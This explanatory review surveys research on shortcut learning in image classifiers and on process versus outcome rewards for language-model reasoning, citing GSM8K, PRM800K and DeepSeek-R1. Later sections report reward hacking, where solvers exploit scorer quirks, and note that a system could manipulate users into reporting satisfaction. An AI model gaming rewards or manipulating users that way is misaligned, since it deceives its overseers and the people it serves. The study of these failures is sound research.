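where *p* is the probability the first model gives the correct label, γ sets how strongly errors count, and β balances the classes. A further penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones. With γ = 4.4, an example at 5% gets about 63 times the weight of an example at 99% in the same class. On Waterbirds, this setting gave the four groups 15%, 23%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, not far from 25% each.

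AFR relies on the same idea as Just Train Twice but asks for less.

| | Just Train Twice | AFR |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Must stop early | Trains to the end |
| Errors come from | The training set | Held-out examples |
| Second stage trains | A whole network | The last layer |
| Extra time over standard training | 205% | 6% |
| Group labels | For tuning | For tuning |

The first model can train to the end because it isn't trained on the held-out examples and so can't memorise them. AFR also needs few group labels. On Waterbirds, tuning it with five labelled validation photographs worked almost as well as using the full set. However, holding out a fifth of the data leaves less for training the earlier layers, and a random fifth of Waterbirds contains only about 11 waterbirds on land.

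AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, while Liu and colleagues reported 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. Some of AFR's gain over standard training comes from balancing the classes, since the gain was already considerable with γ set to 0, which leaves only the class balancing.

The CelebA result points to a limit on any method of this kind. Blond men were the worst group, but the second-worst group was 14 times as large and took much more of the total weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, and it couldn't balance the groups either. The features were good enough, since last-layer retraining with balanced weights reached 86%, but the first model's errors didn't contain enough information about which group each photograph belonged to.

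### What stays in the earlier layers

A last layer can change the weight of each number it receives, but it can't separate two features mixed in one number. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that this matters on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Among lesions without a patch, DFR raised accuracy on malignant cases from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on benign cases from 94.3% to 77.7%.

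They then mapped which parts of the image activated individual units. Some units responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and DFR handled these well. It also kept some mixed units, which responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The researchers acknowledge that such maps aren't always reliable, and they looked at only a few examples.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, directly measured each layer's role. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean data, where the shortcut was uninformative, and the rest on skewed data. The two kinds of training ran in parallel so that the blocks could adapt to each other. For one network on Waterbirds, error on clean test images was 2.1% when every block trained on clean data and 18.2% when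 every block trained on skewed data. They measured how much of that 16-point difference each block accounted for.

No single block accounted for all of the damage. When only the last layer trained on clean data, 67% to 88% of the damage disappeared, depending on the dataset and the network. This largely supports DFR, but a new last layer did not repair the other 12% to 33%. When the earlier blocks trained on clean data and only the last layer trained on skewed data, there was little or no damage in most cases. The last layer therefore causes much of the damage, but only if the earlier layers have already made the shortcut easy to use.

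Tsoy and Konstantinov call these two processes forgetting the core feature and encoding the shortcut. Forgetting happens mostly in late layers, while encoding happens earlier, at a depth that depends on the shortcut. Networks encoded a digit in the corner of an image in earlier blocks than they encoded gender in CelebA, so retraining the same layers every time is unlikely to be the best remedy. These figures are for networks pretrained on ImageNet, so their earlier layers started with some ability to detect the core feature.

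### Comparing right and wrong answers

Methods based on errors ignore correct predictions or give them less weight. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses both correct and incorrect predictions. If a network correctly labels one photograph "waterbird" and wrongly gives a photograph of a landbird the same label, whatever the two photographs have in common may be the shortcut.

Their method works on the numbers that enter the last layer, written as a vector **v**. It searches for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix *A*, and keeps only the part of **v** that lies along them:

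**s** = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ**v**.

It adjusts *A* until the last layer gives the same label from **s** alone, for correct and incorrect predictions alike, while keeping **s** close to **v**. Then it retrains the last layer to minimise

λ × (loss on **v**) / (loss on **s**),

which rewards weights that give the right label from the whole vector and the wrong one from the suspected shortcut.

ShortcutProbe used no group labels, even for tuning, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on CelebA. In the same comparison, AFR scored 88.7% and 77.8%, and a weaker version of DFR that balanced classes instead of groups scored 90.3% and 72.2%. The CelebA result is more informative because the Waterbirds validation photographs already break the link between bird and background.

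It is less clear that the method finds the shortcut. A landbird and a waterbird may share a label because they really look alike, and the search does not rule that out. On chest X-rays, the method still helped when the directions in *A* were random, so part of the gain may come from the penalty itself.

The method also depends on the network making informative mistakes. It brought almost no improvement when applied to the Waterbirds training set, which the network had already fitted. Zheng and colleagues treat the highest-loss half of each class as the wrong predictions, so there is always something to compare. But if every held-out waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, that half still contains no counterexamples, and the retrained layer can keep using the background without raising its loss on the full images.

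## Training models to disagree, 2022 onwards

If every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land, a model that relies on the background makes no errors on that data. That leaves no misclassified photographs to give more weight to, and the labels can't show whether the task is to recognise birds or backgrounds. In 2022, two groups of researchers proposed training several models that all fit the labels but give different answers on unlabelled photographs. A person can then label a few of the photographs the models disagree about and keep the model that gets them right.

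### Two rules that fit the same labels

The table shows four training photographs, a fifth without a label, and the answers of two rules.

| Photograph | Label | Bird rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | Waterbird | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Gull over the sea | Waterbird | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Sparrow in a forest | Landbird | Landbird | Landbird |
| Woodpecker in bamboo | Landbird | Landbird | Landbird |
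| Gull in a forest | None | Waterbird | Landbird |

Both rules classify the first four photographs correctly, and a thousand more of the same kind would not distinguish the rules. The fifth photograph is useful even without a label because it shows that the rules differ, and its label would show which one is right.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned this idea into a training method, DivDis. It uses one network with several last layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers but make separate predictions. Besides the labelled training data, it needs unlabelled examples in which the shortcut sometimes fails. Training minimises

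Σ *L*(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σ *I*(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σ *R*(*fᵢ*),

where *L* is the cross-entropy loss of head *fᵢ* on the labelled data, *I* is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on the unlabelled data, and *R* is a safeguard explained below. The λs set the strength of the last two terms.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

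Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often the first head outputs *a* and the second outputs *b* on the same photograph, *p*(*a*) is how often the first outputs *a*, and *p*(*b*) is how often the second outputs *b*. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show each kind of bird equally often on each background, and the first head classifies by the background. The mutual information then depends on what the second head does.

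| Second head's rule | Agreement with first head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% | 0.69 |
| Bird | 50% | 0 |
| Opposite of the background | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always "waterbird" | 50% | 0 |

The method uses mutual information instead of simply rewarding disagreement because of the third row, where a head that always contradicts the first one still relies on the background. It includes *R* because of the last row, where a head could fit the training labels but give every unlabelled photograph the same answer. *R* penalises a head if its label proportions on the unlabelled data are far from the expected ones.

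In a simple task with points on a plane, the two heads first learned nearly the same rule. Their rules diverged only after about 100 training steps, once both heads fitted the labels.

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, 16 in most of the experiments, and DivDis keeps the head that is most accurate on them. On images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, one label was enough. Labelling random examples also works but takes more labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if two heads differ in accuracy by 50 percentage points, about 35 random labels are enough to pick the better one with 95% certainty.

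### Results without counterexamples

Lee and colleagues removed every conflicting example from the training sets of Waterbirds and MultiNLI and used the original validation sets as unlabelled data. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
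| Standard training | 60.5% | 7.0% | 53.2% | 22.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.6% | 26.5% | 80.0% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 55.6% | 47.1% | 79.1% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 87.6% | 82.4% | 79.9% | 71.5% |

Just Train Twice and group DRO had no counterexamples to give more weight to, so their failure on Waterbirds is unsurprising. The comparison also favours DivDis, which had unlabelled photographs with uninformative backgrounds and 16 extra labels. In a fairer test, the researchers also gave extra labelled examples to standard training and last-layer retraining. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either with 128, so most of its advantage must come from the unlabelled data.

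DivDis did worse than standard training on one version of CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair and the shortcut was high cheekbones. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for standard training and 83.7% for group DRO. DivDis is also less useful when the training data contain counterexamples to the shortcut. On the ordinary CelebA task it scored 55.0%, far below the 81.1% of Just Train Twice. But on ordinary Waterbirds it scored 85.6%, about the same as Just Train Twice, and was less sensitive to tuning. It still reached 81.0% when the researchers chose its settings by average accuracy.

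The researchers also tested DivDis on a shortcut that arose naturally. In a collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a model can detect the treatment instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the chance that the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one from 71.7% to 73.7%. This small gain depended on knowing about the drains, because the researchers had selected unlabelled X-rays with and without drains in equal numbers.

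A harder test combined four small pictures in each image, any of which was enough to predict the label. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% using the handwritten digit but only 53.4% using the photograph of an object, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained to use the photograph reached 68.7%. Pushing the heads apart therefore did not ensure that one learned the hardest feature.

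### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains whole models one after another. The first model gets standard training. The second must fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples. With two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled example is

−log(*p*₁*q*₂ + *q*₁*p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the two models give "waterbird", and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities they give "landbird". The sum in brackets is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both are 99% confident in "waterbird", the penalty is 3.9. If the second is 99% confident in "landbird", it is 0.02.

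This penalty is based on a worst-case argument. If some model is right on both the training data and the new data, the first model's error on the new data can be no larger than its greatest possible disagreement there with a model that fits the training labels. D-BAT looks for the model that fits those labels and disagrees most with the first, and it doesn't need labels for the new data to do so.

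D-BAT's penalty applies to each example separately, so it works with small batches, whereas mutual information needs statistics over many examples. The penalty is lowest when the second model contradicts the first on every unlabelled example, while mutual information is lowest when the two models' answers are unrelated, which for two balanced classes means they agree half the time.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on the two-part images that Kirichenko and colleagues later used to study last-layer retraining. They used the version where the digit on top always matches the object below during training. On test images where the halves were unrelated, standard training scored 52.9% for coats and dresses and 50.0% for cars and trucks. D-BAT raised these scores to 94.8% and 73.3%. D-BAT's second model is a new network, so it can learn a feature that the first one never learned, which a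 new last layer can't do.

The unlabelled images did not have to show the same objects. When the bottom halves contained other kinds of clothing, accuracy on coats and dresses was still 89.0%. But when animals and other objects replaced the cars and trucks, accuracy on the vehicles was only 58.0%.

Unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled photographs are all brighter than the training photographs, the second model could classify dark photographs by their background and reverse that rule for bright ones. It would fit the labels and disagree with the first model without learning anything about birds. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a different feature. The right penalty strength also ranged from 1 to one millionth, depending on the network and the data.

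### Dependence on the unlabelled data

Each method works best with a particular kind of unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* by varying how often the shortcut gives the right answer in the unlabelled data.

If the background is wrong in every unlabelled photograph, the bird rule always contradicts the background rule, which D-BAT rewards. DivDis penalises mutual information between the rules' predictions, which is at its maximum when they always contradict each other, so DivDis training leads away from the bird rule to a compromise. If the background is right half the time, the two rules' predictions are unrelated, which DivDis rewards. D-BAT still rewards more disagreement, which pushes the model towards calling every bird on water a landbird, even though this contradicts the training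 labels.

Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple task with straight-line boundaries and found the same pattern on the images of digits and vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the unlabelled data moved away from the best mix for each method, and tuning the penalty's strength did not make up for the lost accuracy. When the shortcut was right on every unlabelled example, both methods did no better than chance, because no unlabelled example could distinguish the two rules.

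The effect was much smaller on CelebA. The table gives average accuracy at recognising hair colour after training on data where gender always predicted it. For a closer comparison with D-BAT, the researchers used a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another.

| Share of unlabelled data where gender gives the right answer | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
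| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method performs best where the theory predicts, but moving the mix from 0% to 50% changes accuracy by less than two points. The exact mix may therefore matter less for natural photographs than for artificial images, as long as the unlabelled data contain plenty of counterexamples. Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix, or combining the two penalties according to an estimate of the mix, but both are difficult if nobody knows what the shortcut is.

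#### Dependence on the network

Their other main objection is that the results depend on the choice of network. Across ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, DivDis's worst-group accuracy on the version of Waterbirds without counterexamples ranged from 7.8% to 70.5%, even though they always counted the better of its two heads. The network that did best on Waterbirds was not the best on a second dataset, Office-Home. Training up to five models or heads instead of two did not meaningfully improve results, and DivDis did worse with 64 heads.

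More disagreement cannot guarantee a good rule, because there are too many ways to disagree. Even with four unlabelled examples and two classes, there are seven sets of answers that each get at most half the examples right, and any two of them agree on at most half. A flexible network could produce any of these while fitting the training labels perfectly. The methods work only if the network already tends towards rules like the intended one. Pretraining on ordinary photographs can create that tendency.

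In the same experiments, diversification usually helped, but it still needed a suitable network. D-BAT's second model did better than its first on nine of the ten networks, and the better DivDis head beat standard training on eight, although some of the margins were small. Standard training also depended on the network, with worst-group accuracy ranging from 7.0% to 35.6%.

### Disagreement as a way to choose examples

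If the data do contain some counterexamples, developers can use disagreement without training models to disagree. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* compares a network with a copy saved early in its training. The method has three steps:

1. Run both versions on held-out examples, without using their labels.
2. Select the examples on which the two sets of predicted probabilities differ most, and get labels for those.
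3. Continue training only the last layer of the finished network on these examples, sampling the classes equally often.

The two-feature model from the worked example shows why this could find counterexamples. Suppose the early version has a weight of 2 on the bird and 1 on the background, and the finished version has the reverse. For a waterbird on water, both logits are 3, so both versions give "waterbird" a probability of 95%. The versions differ only when the bird and background conflict. For a waterbird on land, the early version's logit is 1 and the finished version's is −1, so they give "waterbird" probabilities of 73% and 27%.

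The result would be the same if the early version relied more on the background. Just Train Twice, by contrast, assumes that the early model is the one that fails on counterexamples. This assumption is wrong on CivilComments, because worst-group accuracy falls as training continues. The table compares worst-group accuracy for different ways of choosing the held-out examples.

| Examples for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
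|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Largest errors of the early version | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Largest disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| All held-out data, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Using disagreement works almost as well as using group labels for the whole held-out set, and it requires class labels for less than 3% of it. However, the researchers still used some group labels to choose the settings. Disagreement may work better than errors on CivilComments partly because the largest errors include the noisiest examples. After retraining on the comments that the early version got wrong, the network still got only about 1% of them right.

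It is less clear that disagreement works by finding counterexamples. It raised the worst groups' share of the selected examples from 7% to 24% on CivilComments, but only from 1% to 2% on CelebA and from 2% to 4% on MultiNLI. Random examples did almost as well on three of the four datasets, so much of the benefit may come from adjusting the last layer on a small, class-balanced set.

The researchers expect the method to do poorly when the shortcut is always right. The two versions may still disagree on some examples, but the shortcut would match every held-out label.

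### Why agreement is weak evidence

A common way to improve accuracy is to train several networks from different random starting points and combine their predictions. Such an ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. But if they all learn to classify birds by the background, they will all call a gull in a forest a landbird, and combining their predictions won't correct the error.

Lee and colleagues tested an ordinary two-member ensemble on Waterbirds without counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 34.8%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. The ensemble did better than the 7.0% they report for standard training, a difference they don't explain, but still worse than guessing. Using extra labels to choose the better member raised its worst-group accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither member followed the right rule.

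An experiment by Benoit and colleagues shows more directly that networks can agree on a bad rule. They ran DivDis and D-BAT on networks without pretraining, which produced rules with worst-group accuracies of only 28.9% and 25.3% on Waterbirds. They then trained pairs of new networks to imitate each rule and measured how often each pair agreed on new photographs. The pairs agreed 91% and 89% of the time, compared with 84% for pairs trained on the true labels. High agreement showed that a rule was easy for this kind of network to learn, whether or not it was the right one.

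### Shared errors in language models

Language models share many errors even when different companies train them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time, and Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between those two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a second strong model may be a poor check on the first one's mistakes.

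Shared errors can make voting worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions but, as with the heads in DivDis, choosing the right answer required information that the models' agreement did not provide.

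Disagreement between models can still help identify wrong answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs a second model on the first model's answer and measures how improbable each token is under the second model. The second model doesn't have to generate an answer, and the method needs no correct answers for comparison. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a second model prone to the same error would also assign the wrong answer a high probability.

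All three studies evaluate the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. If one model solves an equation correctly and another reaches the same number by luck, comparing their answers would not reveal the faulty solution.

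## Language models: rewarding steps or rewarding answers, 2022 to early 2025

An image classifier outputs only a label, so researchers needed experiments to find out whether it had relied on the bird or the background. Language models seemed to make this easier once they wrote out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. A person can read the steps and find a mistake behind a correct answer. Developers can also reward a model for its steps (a process reward) and not just for its final answer (an outcome reward). In 2022 and 2023, two research teams compared the two and found advantages in judging steps, but by early 2025 developers had moved towards rewarding answers.

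Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) caution in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that most of a language model's reasoning happens inside the network and that the written steps may not represent it. A flawless written solution therefore doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way, though a wrong step does show that the text fails to justify the answer.

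### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a language model teach itself from its own solutions. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep the solutions with the correct final answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and let it try again. If it now reaches that answer, keep the solution but delete the hint.
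4. Train the original model to reproduce everything kept, and start again with the result.

The second step works like an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates following the gradient

Σ E[ 1(*ŷ* = *y*) ∇ log *p*(*ŷ*, *r̂* | *x*) ],

where *x* is the question, *y* the correct answer, and *r̂* and *ŷ* the reasoning and answer that the model wrote. The first factor is 1 whenever the answer is correct, whatever the reasoning was like. The second raises the probability of the whole text, including any faulty steps. A waterbird photograph that a classifier already gets right for a bad reason has little further effect on it, but here a lucky solution becomes a text for the model to imitate.

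How often a flawed solution still reaches the right answer depends on the task. When the model added long numbers, a mistake in the working nearly always led to a wrong answer. In CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, a random guess is right 20% of the time. In one question, a squirrel has run up to its home, and the model must say where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded, correctly, that the answer was "tree".

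STaR still improved accuracy. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 36.6% on CommonsenseQA when given only worked examples, 60.0% after training on answers without reasoning, and 72.5% after STaR. The reasoning seems to have improved too. On questions that the model answered correctly both before and after STaR, crowd workers were 30% more likely to prefer the later explanation.

When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied solutions, they got more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and training on these made the models worse. In the addition task, the written working became nonsensical. They did not settle how to filter out bad reasoning on tasks where guessing often succeeds.

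### Grade-school maths at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often correct answers came with bad reasoning. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. Final-answer error is the share of test problems a model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of its correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, people checked the steps of 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

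One of the problems is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12. A solution with a correct answer but an invalid step is called a flawed positive.

The researchers trained the solver in several ways. The most process-based method trained it to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. The most outcome-based method used STaR's filter without the hints, starting from a model that had been given only five worked examples.

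They also trained two reward models, which are language models that score solutions. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. The process reward model learned to predict whether all the steps so far were correct, using 9,856 step labels based on human judgements. The solver could then train on its highest-scoring solutions or, with the process reward model, on solutions built by choosing the highest-scoring next step each time.

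At test time, each solver wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose one by majority vote on the answer or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

| What the solver trained on | How they chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
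| Human solutions, then own with correct answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then own with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions with high outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
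| Human solutions, then own with high outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then own with high process-model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The solvers in the first two rows did about equally well on final answers, but the one trained only on correct answers had flawed steps behind a fifth of its correct answers. These trace error rates are rough. If an error counts only when both human raters marked it, the rate is 7.9% for that solver and 4.8% for the other. If one rater is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%, so the solver trained only on correct answers has the higher rate either way. On somewhat harder problems from another dataset, all the models got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, with no clear pattern by type of training.

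### Why outcome-trained reward models judged steps

The outcome reward model cut trace error sharply, although it was trained without labels showing which steps were wrong. For the solver trained on human solutions, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct final answers, so a scorer that checked only the final answer could not have reduced it.

Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels only 77% of the time. If a solution goes wrong at its fourth step and ends in a wrong answer, the outcome label for every step is "incorrect", even though the first three steps are fine. Since good opening steps usually lead to correct answers, a model trained on many outcome labels tends to score those steps highly, as a person would.

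The researchers suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for the model than working out the answer. If so, the situation is the reverse of Waterbirds, because the property people care about is also the easier one to learn. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to a correct answer. In other settings, undesirable behaviour can raise the score, for example when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

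One complication is that some of these outcome reward models started from the parameters of a solver that had already learned from human solutions. But the solver with 5.5% trace error had not trained on human solutions, and neither had its reward model. Its error was much lower than the 12.4% of the comparable solver that trained directly on correct answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning (2026)* builds on a similar idea, rewarding a model only for correctly judging whether an answer is right, to improve its checks of individual steps.

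Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback. But when they trained the solver with each reward model, the outcome model, which imitates step feedback, did as well as the process model, which learned from human step labels. Their results therefore don't favour human step labels over the imitation.

### 800,000 step labels at OpenAI

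In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison at OpenAI, using models based on GPT-4 and a harder dataset, MATH. People labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral (for example, valid but unhelpful), and usually stopped at the first negative step. The training set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had.

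To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that the current process reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, which meant the model had missed at least one mistake. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. Like an error set, this selection rarely includes flawed positives, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

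The process reward model's score for a solution is the product of its probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps, each at 98%, give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten is at 5% instead, the score drops to 0.04. The outcome reward model gives a single score at the end.

For each of 500 test problems, a fixed solver generated 1,860 solutions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Lightman and colleagues then checked whether the selected solutions had the correct final answers. They ran a similar test on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions per question.

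| How they chose a solution | MATH | Recent exams |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and labelled the same solutions in three ways. Labelling each step up to the first error worked best. Marking a whole solution correct only if every step passed came second, and marking it correct if the final answer was right came last.

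Flawed positives probably explain most of the difference between the last two, since a final-answer check counts them as correct. But step labels still helped when the large model had already caught flawed positives. Lightman and colleagues think this is because step labels show where a solution went wrong. If a twelve-step solution fails at step nine, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, which is little information on hard problems, where most solutions fail.

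Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Uesato and colleagues mainly to the number of labels. In Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiments, step labels did better than outcome labels for the same number of solutions, but a small set of step labels worked only about as well as a large set of outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues expect few flawed positives (right answers reached through wrong reasoning) in maths, while Lightman and colleagues suspect that the MATH dataset has unusually many.

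### Choosing solutions is not training a solver

Lightman and colleagues deliberately left training the solver with reinforcement learning for later work. In that kind of training, a model tries out solutions and the rewarded ones become more likely. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results, OpenAI wrote that process supervision has the important benefit of training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. That is a reasonable prediction, but the experiment tested only how well the reward models choose among finished solutions. It graded those choices by their final answers, so the 78.2% doesn't measure how many of the chosen solutions had sound steps.

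Choosing among solutions is easier for a reward model than guiding a solver's training, because the solver doesn't adapt to the scores. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solver had to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Its solution didn't account for Bob having two balls of the colour he received, so its answer was half the true value, and the process reward model accepted the mistake. A solver trained on these scores could learn to make more such mistakes.

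The outcome reward model showed a mild version of this problem even without training the solver. On the easiest problems, its accuracy fell slightly as it chose from more solutions, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored too highly. The process reward model largely kept its accuracy in the same test.

### Why practice moved to outcome rewards

Step labels are expensive, whereas a program can check a final answer at almost no cost. Lightman and colleagues collected almost 1.1 million step labels to keep 800,000, and they accepted only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used an automatic procedure instead of human labellers to produce a dataset four times the size of PRM800K. For the open models tested, reward models trained on these labels chose better solutions to MATH problems than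 those trained on PRM800K, possibly because the human labels were for GPT-4's solutions. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically do poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

Cheaper labels also don't prevent reward hacking, in which a solver exploits the reward model's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit quirks of the scorer without reasoning any better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this weakness by checking answers with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned judge of steps brings back the weakness that RLVR had removed for answers. By December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek was already using rules to check answers wherever possible,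 an approach its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as resistant to manipulation.

A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described using this approach to train R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3's base model, without first showing it any human solutions. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a method called GRPO scored them against one another. Two automatic checks determined the reward, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the right tags. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised report. DeepSeek's researchers had avoided human solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

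They had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

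These were practical objections, and the researchers say their own failure doesn't show that process rewards can't work. They also found that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, they judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation, though they give no figures for that comparison.

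The AIME scores count only final answers, so they don't show how often R1-Zero's reasoning was sound. Its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

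## What an outcome reward does to a lucky answer

GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, compares a model's solutions to the same question. If some answers are right and others wrong, GRPO makes every solution with a right answer more likely, even if its reasoning is invalid. If all the answers are right, the rewards have no effect on the model, however bad the reasoning.

### A group with some wrong answers

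For each question, the model writes a group of solutions, or rollouts. A program gives each rollout a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The advantage of rollout *i* is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) / SD,

where the mean and the standard deviation (SD) are those of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one.

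Suppose six of eight rollouts reach the correct answer, and two of those six are flawed positives. That share is realistic, since *FAPO* (2025) found that flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of correct rollouts across various models before this kind of training. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Rollouts | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 4 | 1 | +0.58 |
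| Correct answer, flawed reasoning | 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

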